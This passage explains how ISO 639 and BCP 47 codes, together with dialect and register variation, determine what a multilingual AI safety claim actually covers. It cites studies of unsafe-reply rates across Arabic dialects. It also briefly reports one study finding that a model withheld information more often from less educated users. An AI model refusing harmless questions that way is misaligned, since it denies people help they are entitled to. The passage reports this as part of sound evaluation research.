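The inclusion rule depends on a published list of what each broad category contains. For languages, the usual list is ISO 639, the international standard behind short codes such as "en" for English and "sw" for Swahili. Phones, websites and library catalogues depend on it. The standard was split across several documents until ISO's *Code for individual languages and language groups* (2023) merged them into one set of rules. The codes themselves are in online tables.

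### Four sets of codes

For historical reasons, the codes come in four sets. There is no Set 4, because the old Part 4 contained guidelines.

| Set | Length | What the codes identify | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two letters | Major languages, mostly national ones | ar (Arabic) |
| 2 | Three letters | A larger number of well-known languages, and some groups | ara (Arabic) |
| 3 | Three letters | All individual languages | arz (Egyptian Arabic) |
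| 5 | Three letters | Language groups | gem (Germanic languages) |

Set 3 is by far the largest. Drude (2017), in *Languages, ‘Languoids’, and ISO-codes for Language Diversity and Variation*, counted 7,864 entries in it and about 200 in Set 1. The sets overlap, and one language can have up to three codes. A longer code is not necessarily more precise. The Library of Congress' *Code Search Result* for Arabic lists "ara" and "ar" as synonyms, so changing "ar" to "ara" in a model card adds no information.

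A Maintenance Agency looks after the standard, and separate organisations manage its sets of codes. SIL Global, a Christian organisation known for language research and Bible translation, manages Set 3. Linguists and speakers can ask SIL to add, merge, split or withdraw codes.

ISO defines a language mainly by whether people understand each other. It starts from the idiolect, one person's way of using language in one type of situation. An individual language is the largest set of idiolects connected by high mutual intelligibility, either directly or through a chain. In a chain, the people of each village might understand those of the next, while those at the two ends understand each other badly or not at all. ISO also accepts a set of idiolects that society treats as an equivalent unit. Ethnologue, SIL's catalogue of the world's languages, describes similar criteria for Set 3, in which a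 common literature and a shared identity help settle doubtful cases.

### The 28 languages in "Arabic"

Arabic is one language in Sets 1 and 2 but many in Set 3. ISO 639 handles this with the macrolanguage, which groups several individual languages under one code. Constable (2009), in *Criteria for languages?*, describes the macrolanguage as a compromise between "clumpers", mostly librarians, and "splitters", mostly at Ethnologue. Ethnologue's *Arabic* explains that people treat Arabic as a single language in some contexts and as several in others.

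The macrolanguage contains 28 individual languages, including these ten:

| Code | Individual language | Where people mainly use it |
|---|---|---|
| arb | Standard Arabic | Formal writing and news across the Arab world |
| arz | Egyptian Arabic | Egypt |
| aec | Saidi Arabic | Southern Egypt |
| ary | Moroccan Arabic | Morocco |
| apc | Levantine Arabic | Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and the Palestinian territories |
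| acm | Mesopotamian Arabic | Iraq |
| afb | Gulf Arabic | The Gulf coast |
| apd | Sudanese Arabic | Sudan |
| acy | Cypriot Arabic | A small community in Cyprus |
| pga | Juba Arabic, a creole | South Sudan |

Suppose a team writes 2,000 test requests in Modern Standard Arabic ("arb" in the table) and reports that its model is safe in "Arabic". Under the inclusion rule, the team has evidence for only one of the 28 languages its claim covers. The others include languages the team may not have heard of, such as Juba Arabic.

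The rules for language tags, which combine ISO 639 codes with other codes, lead to the same reading. In *Tags for Identifying Languages*, Phillips and Davis (2009) write that a macrolanguage code includes all of its languages by definition, and that users can't assume it means any particular one. They add that two languages in the same macrolanguage may differ more than French and Spanish do.

A reader can't tell from the label "ar" whether the team's data contains only Standard Arabic. Plenty of data labelled "ar" probably does, because Phillips and Davis let organisations with a lot of data under "ar" keep using that code for new Standard Arabic text. But the team can't safely assume that its users write Standard Arabic, because children learn it mainly at school and many adults write their text messages in the Arabic they speak at home. The team could fix its claim by writing "Standard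 Arabic (arb)" instead.

A safety claim should also give the date of the code list it uses. Ewell's *'Macrolanguage' versus 'collection'* (2012) quoted a description of the standard that counted more than 30 codes for varieties of Arabic. SIL has since withdrawn the code for Babalia Creole Arabic, because the language turned out not to exist, and merged two Levantine codes. Before the merger, "apc" meant only North Levantine Arabic, spoken in Beirut and Damascus. It now includes South Levantine Arabic, so an old claim to cover "apc" appears to extend to Amman and Jerusalem, although nobody has run a new test. Phillips and Davis promise that a language tag will never become invalid or narrower in scope, but they allow it to become broader. This guarantee is sensible for a library, since old labels stay true, but a safety claim can become false if its label broadens.

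The list also has definite boundaries, unlike the everyday word "Arabic". For example, Judeo-Arabic has its own macrolanguage code, so a claim to cover "ar" doesn't include it.

### Chinese, Serbian and Croatian

"Chinese" (zh) is also a macrolanguage, with 19 individual languages, including Mandarin (cmn), Cantonese (yue), Wu (wuu) and Hakka (hak). Phillips and Davis note that most of them are not mutually intelligible in speech and that their written forms also vary widely. A developer that tests only Mandarin and reports "Chinese" therefore makes much the same mistake as the Arabic team, though it may be harder to notice. People in Hong Kong generally write formal documents in a standard based on Mandarin, so the Mandarin tests may be a fair guide to how the model handles those. But many of the same people write to friends in Cantonese, with words and characters that a reader from Beijing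 may not know.

Serbian (sr), Croatian (hr), Bosnian and Montenegrin have the opposite problem. They have separate codes even though their speakers understand each other easily. In their 2013 talk *The language codes of ISO 639*, Morey, Post and Friedman described the South Slavic dialects as a chain running from northeastern Italy to Bulgaria. They argued that speakers in the middle call their language Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian according to ethnicity. If ISO applied its chain test literally, it might have to put Slovenian and Bulgarian in one language as well. ISO can assign separate codes because its definition also considers how society treats a language.

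ISO 639 has a macrolanguage code for Serbo-Croatian, "hbs", but it is only in Set 3 and few people outside linguistics would recognise it, so a developer is more likely to list the separate languages. A developer that translates one set of prompts into Croatian and lightly edits the translation for Serbian and Bosnian can report three languages. Another that tests Mandarin, Cantonese and Wu with three separately written sets may report only "Chinese". The second developer has probably covered far more variation, but would rank lower by number of codes.

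Sharing a macrolanguage is also a poor guide to how closely two languages are related. Phillips and Davis point out that Romanian and Moldavian, which had separate codes and no shared macrolanguage, are much closer than Cantonese and Wu, which share one. Hindi and Urdu also have no macrolanguage in common, though their speakers can hold a conversation with little trouble. So a developer with good results in one language can't use the macrolanguage table to decide which other languages the results apply to.

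Group codes are broader still. A claim to cover "gem" would include English, German, Swiss German and every other Germanic language. Phillips and Davis advise against using a group code where a code for an individual language would fit. Using a group code in a safety claim would require testing the whole group.

### Reading a language tag

An ISO 639 code identifies only a language. To add a script, a country or a dialect, most software uses a language tag in the BCP 47 format, which Phillips and Davis define. A tag is a series of short codes, called subtags, separated by hyphens. For example, "sr-Latn-RS" means Serbian (sr) in the Latin script (Latn) as used in Serbia (RS). The order is fixed, and software can recognise each type of subtag by its length and position. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) publishes the registry of valid subtags.

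| Subtag | Form | Example | What it asserts | What stays open without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Two or three letters | yue | Cantonese | Nearly every tag must have one |
| Script | Four letters | sr-Latn | Serbian, mainly in Latin letters | The script, if the language has several |
| Region | Two letters or three digits | es-419 | Spanish suited to Latin America and the Caribbean | The country or region |
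| Variant | Five to eight characters, or four if the first is a digit | sl-nedis | The Natisone dialect of Slovenian | The dialect or spelling system |
| Extension | One letter or digit, then more codes | (varies) | Extra information that another body defines | That extra information |
| Private use | "x", then more codes | el-x-attic | Whatever its users have agreed | Nothing in public |

When a language has both a two-letter and a three-letter ISO 639 code, a tag uses the two-letter one. Arabic is therefore "ar", not "ara", but Egyptian Arabic is "arz" because it has no two-letter code. Capital letters make tags easier to read but do not change their meaning.

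Variants can be very precise. The tag "sl-IT-rozaj-biske-1994" identifies the Slovenian of one part of the Resia valley in Italy, written in a spelling system from 1994. But a variant exists only if somebody has registered it, and the speech of most of the world's big cities has no label this exact.

A missing script subtag can mean that the text is in the language's usual script or that the script is unspecified. English speakers nearly always write in Latin letters, so Phillips and Davis tell users to leave "Latn" out of English tags, and readers can assume Latin script without it. Azerbaijani has both a Latin and a Cyrillic form, so the tag "az" doesn't identify the script, and someone who reads one form may not be able to read the other. A developer that tested Azerbaijani only in Latin letters should write "az-Latn", or its claim will include Cyrillic.

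Phillips and Davis recommend tags that are as precise as possible but no more specific than is justified. For an email in German, they think "de" might be enough and "de-CH-1996", which adds Switzerland and the 1996 spelling reform, is probably too much. In a safety claim, however, leaving out a subtag makes the claim broader, so a developer that tested only German as used in Germany should say so, even if "de" would be enough for other purposes.

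Software can also widen a claim by shortening a tag. Cantonese in traditional characters can be tagged "zh-yue-Hant". If a results table has room for only the first part, the entry becomes "zh", and a result for Cantonese appears to cover all 19 Chinese languages. Starting the tag with "yue", as Phillips and Davis prefer, avoids this.

A valid tag does not have to correspond to anything people write. For example, "ar-Cyrl-CO" is valid and means Arabic in Cyrillic letters as used in Colombia. A developer that generated its test conditions by combining every subtag with every other would get many tags like this.

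### Why "ar-EG" does not mean Egyptian dialect

The region subtag is probably the most misleading. Suppose a developer buys 1,000 prompts tagged "ar-EG" and reports the results as "Egyptian Arabic". The tag means only that the prompts are in some kind of Arabic used in Egypt. Newspapers and contracts there are in Standard Arabic, while most conversation in Cairo is in Egyptian Arabic. In the south, many people speak Saidi Arabic, and some Bedouin communities speak Eastern Egyptian Bedawi Arabic. Each of the four has its own code in Set 3, and "ar-EG" could describe any of them.

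Phillips and Davis give a similar warning about Switzerland. The tag "de-CH" means German as used in Switzerland, or Swiss High German. Swiss German, which most people in Zurich speak at home, is a different language with the tag "gsw-CH". An outsider would very likely pick the wrong tag. Phillips and Davis make the same point about Hong Kong, where people have often used "zh-HK" for Cantonese although it means any type of Chinese used there.

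A region subtag can mark text as suitable for readers in a region rather than identify a dialect. For example, a translation agency might reasonably tag a Standard Arabic leaflet "ar-EG" because its prices are in Egyptian pounds. Regional boundaries also don't have to match differences in speech. The tags "en-US" and "en-CA" don't imply that people on either side of Niagara Falls talk differently, and "en-US" doesn't imply that people in Maine and Alabama talk alike.

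The right tag for prompts in Egyptian Arabic is "arz". Before the developer replaces the old tag, which is vague but not wrong, somebody who knows the dialect has to read the prompts. If half of them turn out to be in Standard Arabic, "arz" will be wrong for that half.

### Criticism of the codes

Many linguists dislike ISO 639, and Morey and colleagues put the case against it most fully. Some of their complaints are about respect. The codes look like abbreviations, and some of them abbreviate insults: the code for Idu, a language of northeastern India, is "clk", from the pejorative name Chulikata. Speakers of Galo, also in northeastern India, objected to their code "adl" and could not get it changed, because a code is supposed to be permanent. (Morey and colleagues noticed that Nyishi, a neighbouring language, did get a new code in 2013, so the rule may have softened.)

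They also object to SIL's role. In their view it is a missionary organisation that decides without enough openness and often fails to cite its sources. Cornwell, writing from library science, also complains that SIL has "monopolistic control" over what the world accepts as a language.

Morey and colleagues' deeper objection is that languages are not separate, fixed things that anyone can number. Chaucer's English is mostly unintelligible today, but there is no date on which it became a different language. Geographic boundaries are just as hard to draw. In the Taupota dialect chain in Papua New Guinea, one linguist counted five languages and Ethnologue counted nine. They also worry that governments will treat the codes as an official ruling and deny money or recognition to a community whose language has no code. They end by asking whether anybody needs such a standard, any more than an ISO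 code for each religion or emotion.

Drude answers most of these criticisms, some more convincingly than others. He accepts that the abbreviations can offend but sees no workable replacement, and suggests treating the codes as numbers that happen to be written with letters. He considers dialect chains a general problem that can be solved in practice. He partly agrees with the criticism of SIL and proposes a scientific advisory board, but doubts that anyone else would commit to the work for decades. He also replies that governments could misuse any standard.

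The complaint about dialect chains matters most for a safety claim. If a developer tests one Taupota variety, how much of the chain it may claim to cover depends on whether it uses the linguist's count or Ethnologue's. Neither count measures how far along the chain the model's behaviour stays the same. The other complaints are serious, but an offensive or badly governed code can still identify the right language.

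### Starting from documents instead

Cysouw and Good (2013), in *Languoid, Doculect and Glossonym*, propose defining languages by the documents that record them. People may never agree on what counts as English, but they can agree that a particular book exists and that somebody has described its language as English. Cysouw and Good call the variety recorded in a particular document a doculect. A languoid is any larger unit, such as a dialect, a language or a family, and is defined by the set of doculects in it. A glossonym is a name, such as "English", and the same name can refer to different things. Codes have this problem too. In ISO 639, "bao" is Waimaha, a language of Colombia, but in the *World Atlas of Language Structures* it is Baonan, a language of China.

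Glottolog, an online catalogue, uses a version of this system. It gives every dialect, language and family an identifier of four letters or digits followed by four digits, as in "abcd1234", and lists the sources behind each. A coverage claim could use these identifiers to specify dialects, but when Drude reviewed Glottolog, he found it unreliable for dialects because it had copied them from another database without systematic checks. He still called it the most promising alternative to ISO 639, though he questioned whether its funding would last.

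The idea of a doculect is useful even without the catalogue. A file of 2,000 test prompts is a document, and the language in it is a doculect. If a developer publishes a sample of the file, readers can check whether the prompts labelled "Egyptian Arabic" match what people in Cairo write. They can disagree about the label without disputing what the developer tested. But the developer still needs a name for the larger body of language it thinks the results apply to.

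A team could invent its own name for a category, such as "Gulf casual", and BCP 47 allows such names in a tag after an "x". The team would know what the name meant, but a second team could use it for something else. Phillips and Davis warn that private subtags are "simply useless for information exchange without prior arrangement". Ordinary language names are not much safer. Drude lists one language called Awa in China and another in Papua New Guinea, and most languages have several names.

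ISO 639 codes are much better in this respect because everyone can look them up. Two developers that both write "afb" mean the same thing, even if a linguist would have drawn the border of Gulf Arabic elsewhere. Drude compares the codes to time zones, which divide a continuous change arbitrarily but are useful because everyone uses the same divisions. Cysouw and Good also consider ISO 639 important and useful, and offer their own system as an addition to it. For a coverage claim, the sensible choice is to give the public code first and then the private description, as in "afb, casual messages from Kuwait".

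### Below the individual language

ISO 639 has no codes for the dialects of an individual language, except those it counts as languages themselves. From 2008, a British company worked on a planned sixth part of the standard, which would have given four-letter codes to varieties within languages, but according to Drude the responsible committee rejected it in 2014.

*Scope of denotation for language identifiers*, a guide to Set 3, describes each code as denoting a range of varieties that differ over time, between places and between social groups, so even the narrowest code gives limited information about what was tested. If a developer writes "arz", readers know that it means Egyptian Arabic rather than Moroccan or Standard Arabic, but not whether the prompts came from Cairo or Alexandria, or whether teenagers or civil servants wrote them. Since ISO allows a language to be a chain of varieties,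 readers also can't assume that all its speakers would understand the prompts.

The inclusion rule is also harder to apply at this level. For "Arabic", a reader can ask for the evidence on each of the 28 listed languages. ISO 639 doesn't list the varieties of "Egyptian Arabic", so the developer has to name the ones it tested.

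## Registers, social varieties and other variation within a language

ISO 639 identifies individual languages, and the newer ISO 21636 series of standards describes variation within them. ISO published a general description of the framework in 2023, then the vocabulary and guidance on applying it in 2024. The intended users include developers who need language data for testing, so the series is also relevant to files of safety prompts.

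### Eight dimensions

ISO defines a variety by two kinds of property at once. One is an external fact about the speakers or the occasion, such as coming from East Anglia. The other is a set of features in the language itself, such as its grammar or vocabulary. A 15-year-old's school essay in standard English therefore isn't teenage slang, despite the writer's age. The external facts fall into eight dimensions:

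| Dimension | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Where the speaker comes from | East Anglian English |
| Time | When the speaker uses the language | Victorian English |
| Social group | Age group, profession, class, religion or another group | Teenage slang |
| Medium | Speech, writing or signing | A voice message |
| Situation | The social setting, especially how formal it is | A letter to a judge |
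| Individual speaker | Who the person is | One novelist's English |
| Proficiency | How well the speaker knows the language | A beginner's English |
| Communicative functioning | Anything that helps or hampers the speaker in communicating | Speech after a stroke |

For a safety test with typed prompts, the most important dimensions of variation are probably situation, social group, proficiency, space (which includes regional dialects) and medium (which includes script). Users differ in all five, but the people who write test prompts often don't, because many of them are adult professionals writing carefully in a language they know well.

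Variation over time matters mainly for slang, since teenagers in 2026 may find prompts from 2021 dated. For variation between individuals, what matters most is how many people wrote the prompts. If three employees wrote all 2,000, the test reflects only those three people's habits.

Communicative functioning is easy to overlook. ISO's definition of a constraint covers any factor that hampers a person while speaking or writing, which seems to include panic and drunkenness as well as lasting disorders. Many people who write to a chatbot about suicide probably have such a constraint, and a self-harm test written only in calm, complete sentences would not cover them.

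According to ISO, registers, media and proficiency levels have short lists of possible values, while dialects and social varieties have open-ended ones. The inclusion rule from the vehicle standards works only with a predefined list, so a developer could list the main registers of English and claim all of them, but could not do this for every social variety.

### Omitted, inferred and imitated values

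ISO recommends that authors list, side by side, the values they know for the dimensions. If a file contains several varieties, such as a conversation between speakers of two dialects, they should say so.

The series has no codes for any of this. ISO plans to add a way of registering values in a future edition, and for now writes its examples in words. It calls the BCP 47 tag format "far from complete". For example, a London solicitor's letter and a London teenager's text message would both get the tag "en-GB". ISO suggests adding extensions to the tags, either one for each dimension or one for all dimensions. For now, a developer that needs to record register has to describe it in words next to the tag.

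ISO recommends marking any dimension the author leaves out as "unspecified", or "unknown" if nobody knows its value. Authors may instead adopt a convention for what an omission means, if they explain it prominently. In ISO's example, leaving out proficiency means that only native speakers are included. Under the inclusion rule, however, a claim to cover "English" with no further detail includes learners' English. Authors should therefore always state proficiency in a safety claim.

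An author who isn't certain of a value should say so, as in ISO's example "Bavarian (certainty: inferred)". If a developer takes prompts from its chat logs and guesses from the slang that teenagers wrote them, it should label the age group "inferred" so that readers know it didn't ask the writers their ages.

When someone deliberately uses a variety that isn't their own, ISO recommends adding a label such as "imitated" to that variety only, as in "Victorian English (imitated)". One of ISO's examples is an author who uses expressions that seem typical of a social group to which the author doesn't belong. An adult employee who writes test prompts in teenage slang is doing the same thing.

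So is a language model that writes them. ISO's framework covers language use involving machines, and though it is hard to say which variety is natural for a model, no model is a teenager or learned English at school in Chengdu. If a model wrote 500 prompts in the style of teenage learners, the description should be something like this:

- Social group: teenagers (imitated)
- Proficiency: intermediate learners with Mandarin as their first language (imitated)
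- Medium: written

The results would then be evidence about imitations of teenage learners' English. To claim more, the developer needs to know how good the imitations are. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) includes such a check. Human judges reviewed 30 prompts that the researchers had converted into "noisy" Arabic. They rated 22 as natural or mostly natural, six as understandable but unnatural, and two as invalid or changed in meaning. About a quarter of the prompts were therefore poor examples of what they were meant to represent.

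Simulated mistakes can be particularly unconvincing. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* describes a test in which researchers replaced words with similar-sounding ones. One question begins "How deed voxelotor affect" but spells "scleral icterus" correctly. Few people who can spell voxelotor, a sickle-cell drug, would misspell "did". A developer could catch such problems by showing a sample of the prompts to real teenagers or learners and publishing the share they considered natural.

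### Formality and spelling

Researchers testing whether register affects a model have to change the wording of a request without changing its content. Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) did this in *Out of Style* for systems that search a collection of documents and pass the results to a language model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite questions to be less formal, less readable or more polite, and used software to add typing errors. "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" became "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" They tested two search models and nine language models on four sets of questions.

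Informal wording lowered scores most on a set of real search-engine queries, where one search model's score for finding the answer in the top five documents fell from 0.25 to about 0.15. The other model's score fell by only 16% on the same questions. Averaged over all four sets, typing errors reduced search scores by 18.5% and extra politeness by 6.5%. The informal questions were almost 14 tokens (words or pieces of words) longer on average, so some of the loss may come from the extra words rather than the informality.

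On one set of questions, the complete systems, which include a search step, lost 22.5% of their performance across all the rewrites, while the language models alone lost 10.8%. A developer that tests only the model in casual English therefore can't assume that the result holds for a service that searches before answering.

The style of a patient's message can also affect a model's medical advice. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, changed the style of patients' messages but not the clinical facts. They asked four models, including GPT-4, whether each patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, or get a test or other resource. The table shows the results for managing at home, in percentage points above the baseline.

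| Change to the message | Changed recommendations | Errors that meant too little care |
|---|---|---|
| "Colorful" wording ("wow", "really") | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain wording ("maybe", "sort of") | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |

A change in advice isn't always wrong, since a doctor might reasonably treat a hesitant patient differently from a confident one. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared four models with 36 medical students. Changes in style affected the models' decisions more than the students'. In both studies, a small model had rewritten the messages, so the "colorful" patient messages are imitations too.

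All these models are old, and newer ones may well vary less. The bigger limitation is that the studies measured accuracy and advice, while most safety claims are about refusing harmful requests. There is less controlled evidence on how register affects refusal. *Say It Differently* (2025) reports that the style of a request can greatly change how often models answer it unsafely. That is enough to reject the assumption that results from formal prompts also apply to casual ones, but it doesn't show how large the difference is for a current model.

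### Slang and professional language

Slang can make a model overreact to harmless messages or miss dangerous ones. A teenager who types "kms", short for "kill myself", may be complaining about homework or may be in danger. Teenagers will stop taking a model seriously if it responds to every "kms" with a crisis line, but a model that treats them all as jokes will eventually miss a real emergency. Prompts that use the word "suicide" don't test how well a model distinguishes the two uses of "kms".

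Who grades the replies also matters. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) examined which online remarks young people consider toxic, and found that the older ones were more likely than the younger ones to call a remark toxic. Adult graders may therefore be poor substitutes for teenagers, and 17-year-olds may be poor substitutes for 13-year-olds. However, the study doesn't show whether slang changes a model's refusals.

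The social group dimension also includes technolects, the specialised language of professions and technical fields. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) tested a system that interviews patients with depression and recommends an antidepressant. GPT-4.1 played the patients, using the same medical histories at three levels of health literacy. A patient with high health literacy might say "20 mg of fluoxetine for generalized anxiety disorder", and one with limited health literacy "my morning pill for my nerves". The system matched 81.9% of the medical facts to the right concept for the first group and 47.6% for the second. The accuracy of its recommendations (F1 score, where 1 is perfect) also fell from 0.73 to 0.48.

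Some of this gap is probably due to missing information. The annotators accepted "happy pills" as an accurate way to say "Prozac", but a pharmacist who heard only "happy pills" would have to ask which ones. The finding still matters, because real patients talk like this and the system should also have asked which pills they meant. Shawon and colleagues have not yet compared their simulated patients with real ones. They also used GPT-4.1 for both the patients and the system, so the two may have the same weaknesses.

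### Second-language writing

ISO calls a language as used by people who are still learning it a "learner variety". An enormous number of people use learner varieties of English. In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) rewrote six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning in 38 varieties of English. Eighteen were regional dialects, and 20 were learner varieties that combined ten first languages with two skill levels, basic and intermediate. To imitate a basic learner, a model replaced difficult words, removed grammar that learners usually master later, and added mistakes typical of speakers of the first language. A second model checked that the meaning was preserved.

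The accuracy of the seven tested models fell by up to 46.3% on learner English, compared with at most 12.5% on the dialects. These are the worst cases, and some of the rewritten sentences are hard for people too. For example, a sentence saying that Joe has twice as many cars as Robert became "Joe has twice many car Robert". Real beginners may write such sentences, but the study doesn't measure how often.

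A newer study, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), found smaller effects on a wider range of models. It used requests for writing help that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese. A model translated each request into English several times, at different levels of skill in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation). Another model scored the answers from 34 open models on a five-point scale. A one-point improvement in one of these writing skills, on a four-point scale, was associated with an answer score 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. If the effect is the same at each step, going from the lowest to the highest level would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

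Content and mechanics had two of the larger effects. The effect of mechanics is more surprising, because spelling mistakes usually leave the request intact, whereas a request with few relevant details is harder to answer well in any language. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes into their answers, but they did copy weak organisation and limited vocabulary, so a grader who only looked for errors in the answers would miss much of the difference.

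Neither study tested safety. An older one, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), comes a little closer. It found that Claude withheld information more often from less educated users, and that the models were least accurate for people who were both less educated and non-native speakers. For these users, the risk includes refusals of harmless questions as well as answers to harmful ones.

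### One message in several varieties

Suppose a 16-year-old in São Paulo types: "hii can u explain me why my chest hurt everytime i run?? im lowkey scared lol". This is informal English, teenage English and learner's English at once. A developer that had to file it under one heading would lose the other two. In ISO's framework, it gets a value for each dimension:

| Dimension | Value |
|---|---|
| Space | No regional dialect of English |
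| Time | 2026 |
| Social group | Teenagers |
| Medium | Written |
| Situation | Informal |
| Individual speaker | Unspecified |
| Proficiency | Intermediate learner, first language Portuguese |
| Communicative functioning | Unknown |

The developer could fill in this table only if it knew who wrote the message. "Explain me" suggests a learner and "u" suggests an informal chat, but "my chest hurt" could be a learner's mistake, a typing error or ordinary dialect in East Anglia, where many people leave the "s" off such verbs. If the developer had only the text, it would have to mark the age group and proficiency as inferred.

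The first row is also awkward, because ISO determines a speaker's dialect mainly by where they and their parents grew up. This doesn't work well for someone who learned English in Brazil from American videos.

A harder problem is deciding which test results apply to the message. The developer might have good results for American teenagers' slang and for adult Brazilians' work emails but still lack evidence for a Brazilian teenager's chat messages. Teenagers from many countries who play online games together may also use English in ways that neither group does. ISO notes a similar problem in the history of German, where the middle period of the Bavarian dialect is not the same as Bavarian during the middle period of German, but it leaves such cases aside. The framework lets a developer describe any combination of varieties but has no rule for when results from one combination apply to another.

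## Dialects and regional standards

Most safety tests use the standard form of a language, because test writers learned to write it at school, but many users write in a dialect. A developer that tested only standard Arabic or standard English has to decide whether the results also support a claim about dialects such as Moroccan Arabic or Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore.

### Where a dialect begins and ends

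In ISO's framework for language varieties, belonging to a dialect is a matter of degree. Dialect areas overlap, and ISO suggests that a dialect is often best defined by similarity to a typical core. One person's speech can be close enough to two cores to count as both dialects. Someone who grew up in Norfolk and moved to Manchester at age ten may sound partly like each place, and ISO would name the main dialect and mention the other's influence.

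Specialists also disagree about how many dialects a language has, what to call them and where they end. For a little-known dialect, ISO recommends citing a scholarly work that describes it. Its example cites an 1877 glossary for Cheshire English. A developer could do the same, preferably with a more recent work.

Dialect labels are useful even though the borders between dialects are blurred. For *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote and labelled about 24,000 prompts in standard Arabic and five dialects. The labellers' agreement was slightly higher on the dialect (0.91) than on whether a prompt was safe (0.88), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The writers were asked to use a particular dialect, so ordinary messages would be harder to label. A claim about "Egyptian Arabic" is therefore strongest for typical Egyptian messages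 and weaker for those that could also come from somewhere else.

The word "standard" can be ambiguous too. Languages spoken in several countries, such as English, Spanish, Portuguese and German, often have more than one standard. "Standard Portuguese" could mean the standard of Portugal or of Brazil, which differ in grammar and everyday words. A developer should say which one it tested. Extending a result from Brazilian to European Portuguese requires the same kind of evidence as extending one from a standard to a dialect.

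A standard usually grew out of one dialect or a small group of them, so some dialects are much closer to it than others. For example, standard Italian is based on Tuscan, so it is closer to what people speak in Florence than to what they speak in Naples. Many people also use both a standard and a dialect, writing to their bank in the standard and to their sister in the dialect. Results from tests in the standard therefore apply to only some of what these people write.

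### The argument for extension

The argument for letting standard results cover dialects goes like this:

1. A dialect shares most of its vocabulary and grammar with the standard.
2. A model that understands a request in the standard will therefore understand the same request in the dialect.
3. Safety training teaches a model to respond to what a request means, not to how it is worded.
4. So the model will refuse harmful requests, and help with harmless ones, about equally often in both.

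This argument is sensible, since a model that refuses a request in British English will probably refuse the same request in Australian English. But each step is a claim about particular dialects and models, and can be false for some of them.

The easiest assumption to accept is that the dialects share most of their vocabulary with standard Arabic. Zaghouani and colleagues wrote separate dialect versions of their prompts mainly where the wording differed, because many harmful expressions are the same or nearly the same in the dialects and the standard. But the amount of overlap varies, and Moroccan Arabic is different enough from the standard to have its own ISO 639 code. The words that differ may also be the ones that matter, since people often have local names for drugs and weapons, and local insults.

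There is decent evidence that models understand dialects fairly well, though some better than others. The models that Lee and colleagues tested lost far less accuracy on English dialects than on learner English. Zaghouani and colleagues trained a classifier, a small model that sorts prompts into safe and unsafe, on six varieties of Arabic. Its F1 score was 0.96 on standard Arabic and 0.85 on Moroccan. For classifying the type of harm, its score was 0.91 on standard Arabic and 0.69 on Moroccan.

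The comparison between dialects in that study is not entirely fair, because all the safe prompts in Egyptian, Algerian and Palestinian Arabic were about adult content. The classifier therefore wasn't tested on telling safe questions about self-harm from unsafe ones in those dialects, as it was in Moroccan. But it was also tested on this in standard Arabic and Syrian and scored 0.96 on both, so the gap for Moroccan is probably real. A shortage of Moroccan examples in the benchmark probably isn't the cause, because there were more of them than Egyptian ones. Zaghouani and colleagues suspect that the classifier's earlier, general training included too little North African Arabic.

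The step about safety training is the weakest. Developers often train a model using a reward model, which scores its replies. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research by Mire and colleagues in which reward models were about 4% less accurate on African American English and often preferred text in mainstream English. If the scores depend partly on dialect, the model may learn from wording as well as meaning.

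An older result suggests that this can happen. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, compared how language models judged speakers of African American English and of standard American English. Models trained with human feedback showed less open prejudice about race but more hidden prejudice, which appeared when the dialect was the only clue. That is what one would expect if training had taught the models to avoid saying certain things about Black people, rather than to stop thinking less of them. (African American English belongs to a social group more than to a region, but the argument for extension is the same.)

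### The same request in six kinds of Arabic

Researchers can also test the conclusion directly, by sending a model the same harmful requests in the standard language and in dialects. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) did this with 8,270 prompts in standard Arabic and in the Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan dialects. They tested Qwen 3.8, a general multilingual model, and three models made for Arabic. The table shows the share of replies that were unsafe or borderline, averaged with equal weight over eleven types of harm.

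| Model | Standard Arabic | Range over the five dialects |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 5.8–8.3% |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.5–13.6% |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 24.1–26.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 1.3% | 3.4–5.9% |

The argument for extending a safety claim from standard Arabic to the dialects held for ALLaM 2. Its average rate across the dialects was no worse, at 0.8 points below its rate in standard Arabic with a margin of error of 0.9 points. Fanar 2 was 1.5 points worse in dialect and Karnak 1 was 3.9 points worse. Qwen 3.8 was by far the safest of the four in standard Arabic, but it had the largest relative increase in dialect, to at least two and a half times its standard Arabic rate.

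Some categories changed much more than the averages. Qwen 3.8's rate of unsafe replies about intellectual property, such as copyright, rose from 3.0% in standard Arabic to between 17.5% and 33.1% in the dialects, which accounts for more than half of its average increase. On weapons of mass destruction, which many people would worry about more, Karnak 1's rate rose from 42.9% to between 50.2% and 59.3%, while ALLaM 2's fell from 19.5% to between 7.4% and 14.3%. Both models received the same prompts, so a dialect's similarity to standard Arabic can't have predicted both results.

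ALLaM 2's improvement may not mean that it is safer, because a model can also give fewer harmful answers when it understands the requests less well.

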